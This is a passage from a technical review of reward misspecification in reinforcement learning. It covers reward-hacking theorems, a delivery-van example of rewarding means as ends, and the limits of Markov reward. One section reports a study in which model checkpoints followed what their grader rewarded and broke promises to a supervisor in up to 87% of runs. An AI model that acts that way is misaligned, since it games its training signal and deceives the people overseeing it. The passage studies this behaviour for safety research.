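Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when all random policies are available, unless the two reward functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state:

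$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is that frequency. If two reward functions weight the frequencies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises the total reward under one function and lowers it under the other, and stochastic policies can produce that change. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score doesn't help, because the same proof applies.

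The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which faulty proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts optimising that proxy as hacking only if the result earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards avoid hacking in this sense. The looser definition is closer to what an operator needs to know, since the reference policy could be the controller already in service, but the operator must still find a way to measure the true reward.

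### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A very small error in the reward can produce the worst possible policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example that could describe a delivery van. The van averages 100 steps on the road before reaching a customer's door. It loses 1 point for each step at the door. A delivery earns 100 points and puts the van back on the road. If the van always delivers, each cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

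Suppose the designer wants the van to learn faster and gives it 5 points for each step at the door instead of the true −1. Always delivering then averages 105/102, or 1.03 per step, while waiting at the door averages 5. Under the policy with the most reward, the van drives to the first door and stays there forever, for a true average of −1, the lowest possible. Any reward above about 0.99 per step at the door, a hundredth of the reward for a delivery, has the same effect.

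The door is valuable only because a delivery comes next. Let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state, which is the future reward, relative to the average, that the best policy can expect from there. Marklund and colleagues describe a proxy that mixes value into the reward $r$ to a degree $\beta$:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the policy that maximises the proxy gets a true average of −1 if the delivery reward is large enough and the road is long enough.

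Designers who learn the reward from people's choices can make the same mistake. Someone comparing two short clips will probably choose the one with the van at the door over the one with the van on the road, because the delivery is closer to complete. A standard reward-learning method treats that choice as evidence that being at the door is good in itself. In Marklund and colleagues' model, if people compare single moves, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

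The theorem covers only the three-state example, though they expect similar failures wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the unrewarding states leading to them are easy to stay in. Potential-based shaping would keep the van out of the trap, because the van would gain points on reaching the door, lose them on leaving, and earn nothing extra by waiting.

### Models that follow their grader

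Unlike the van's policy, which contains no information about who designed its reward, a large language model can learn facts about the graders that score it in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will pass the same tests as one that does what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated what a grader rewards from what company leaders want by changing a model's beliefs about both. They trained two copies of one model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking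 a promise to a supervisor.

The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint mostly followed the grader in both conditions. The 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the main change was that it kept its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence also tended to grow during training in these evaluations, while the results of comparisons between other authorities changed little.

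The results apply to coding tasks and unfinished models. An ordinary driving policy with no concept of a grader could not behave this way. If a model has that concept, a high score is weak evidence of how it will behave when it is not being graded. More varied training cases may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will also get a perfect score on those cases.

### Whether a reward function can express every requirement

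The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Such a reward is easy to construct when the goal is a particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 whenever the controller takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. This requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who already knows that has little need for reinforcement learning.

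Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to rate them equal.
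- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

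The test with the parked car relies on continuity, since it assumes that there is some probability of a crash at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked.

Limits on expected harm can break these conditions. Suppose a vehicle's expected safety cost must not exceed 25, and that more reward is better among policies within the limit:

| | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
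|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Policy B | 20 | 40 | No |
| Half A, half parked | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Half B, half parked | 10 | 20 | Yes |

A is better than B, but the preference reverses once the vehicle spends half its days parked. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no reward function reproduces the whole ranking. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity. Regulators use limits of this kind, such as aviation's allowable probabilities, though a defender of the reward hypothesis could argue that such preferences are irrational.

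*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to completeness because a single number cannot represent goals that people cannot compare. It recommends keeping this limitation in mind and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

Some simple tasks also cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction, whichever it is. Similarly, a car may drive on the left everywhere or on the right everywhere, but it may not switch between them. If both conventions earn the highest score, both sides must be equally good on every road, so a car that switches also earns the highest score. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that a set of policies can be exactly the best set only if it amounts to a free choice among permitted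 actions in each state.

Adding memory solves the traffic problem, because the reward can penalise switching sides if the state includes the side the car has used so far. Reward machines add memory systematically, by moving between several reward functions as events occur. The York team could use one to count unsafe steps and penalise the 21st. An ordinary reward machine can't keep an unlimited count because it has a fixed number of states. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) introduces a version that can.

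Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The constructed reward led the agent to one of two very cautious policies on the list, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire favoured slightly different behaviour. Nobody could write out the full environment of a real vehicle, which the algorithm requires. Even if a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

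*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that Markov rewards are popular largely because many planning and learning algorithms can optimise them. A larger collision penalty would have made the seven driving rewards that favoured a crash rank the parked car first, so their failure did not come from a limit on what rewards can express. Expressivity matters more for safety limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several separate rewards can describe any set of deterministic policies, which is a good reason to keep a safety limit out of the reward and check it separately.

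### Reporting and documenting the reward

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and any shaping separately and reporting both totals. Only three of the eight shaped papers in their detailed group reported accrued reward. Most compared policies on other measures, so readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized them too little. Operational measures are still necessary, and the York tests are good evidence that they help testers find faults. However, these measures can't reveal an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

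Expressing every outcome in money would make the trade-offs easier to question. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10, preventing one death is worth 1.16 million trips. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward function like this but have not built one. They found other outcomes, such as breaking traffic laws, much harder to price.

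Written records are an easier remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. Only one of the ten papers in the detailed group fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues suspect that such gaps are associated with faulty rewards, but they have not tested this. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update throughout a system's life. It records what the system optimises, why the developers chose that objective, and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. The paper's examples, which include a chatbot and a traffic-control project, show that developers can write such reports, but not that the reports prevent failures. A report would at least give a reviewer the reward formula, trip length and time limit needed to compare the total reward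 for a crash with that for a parked car.
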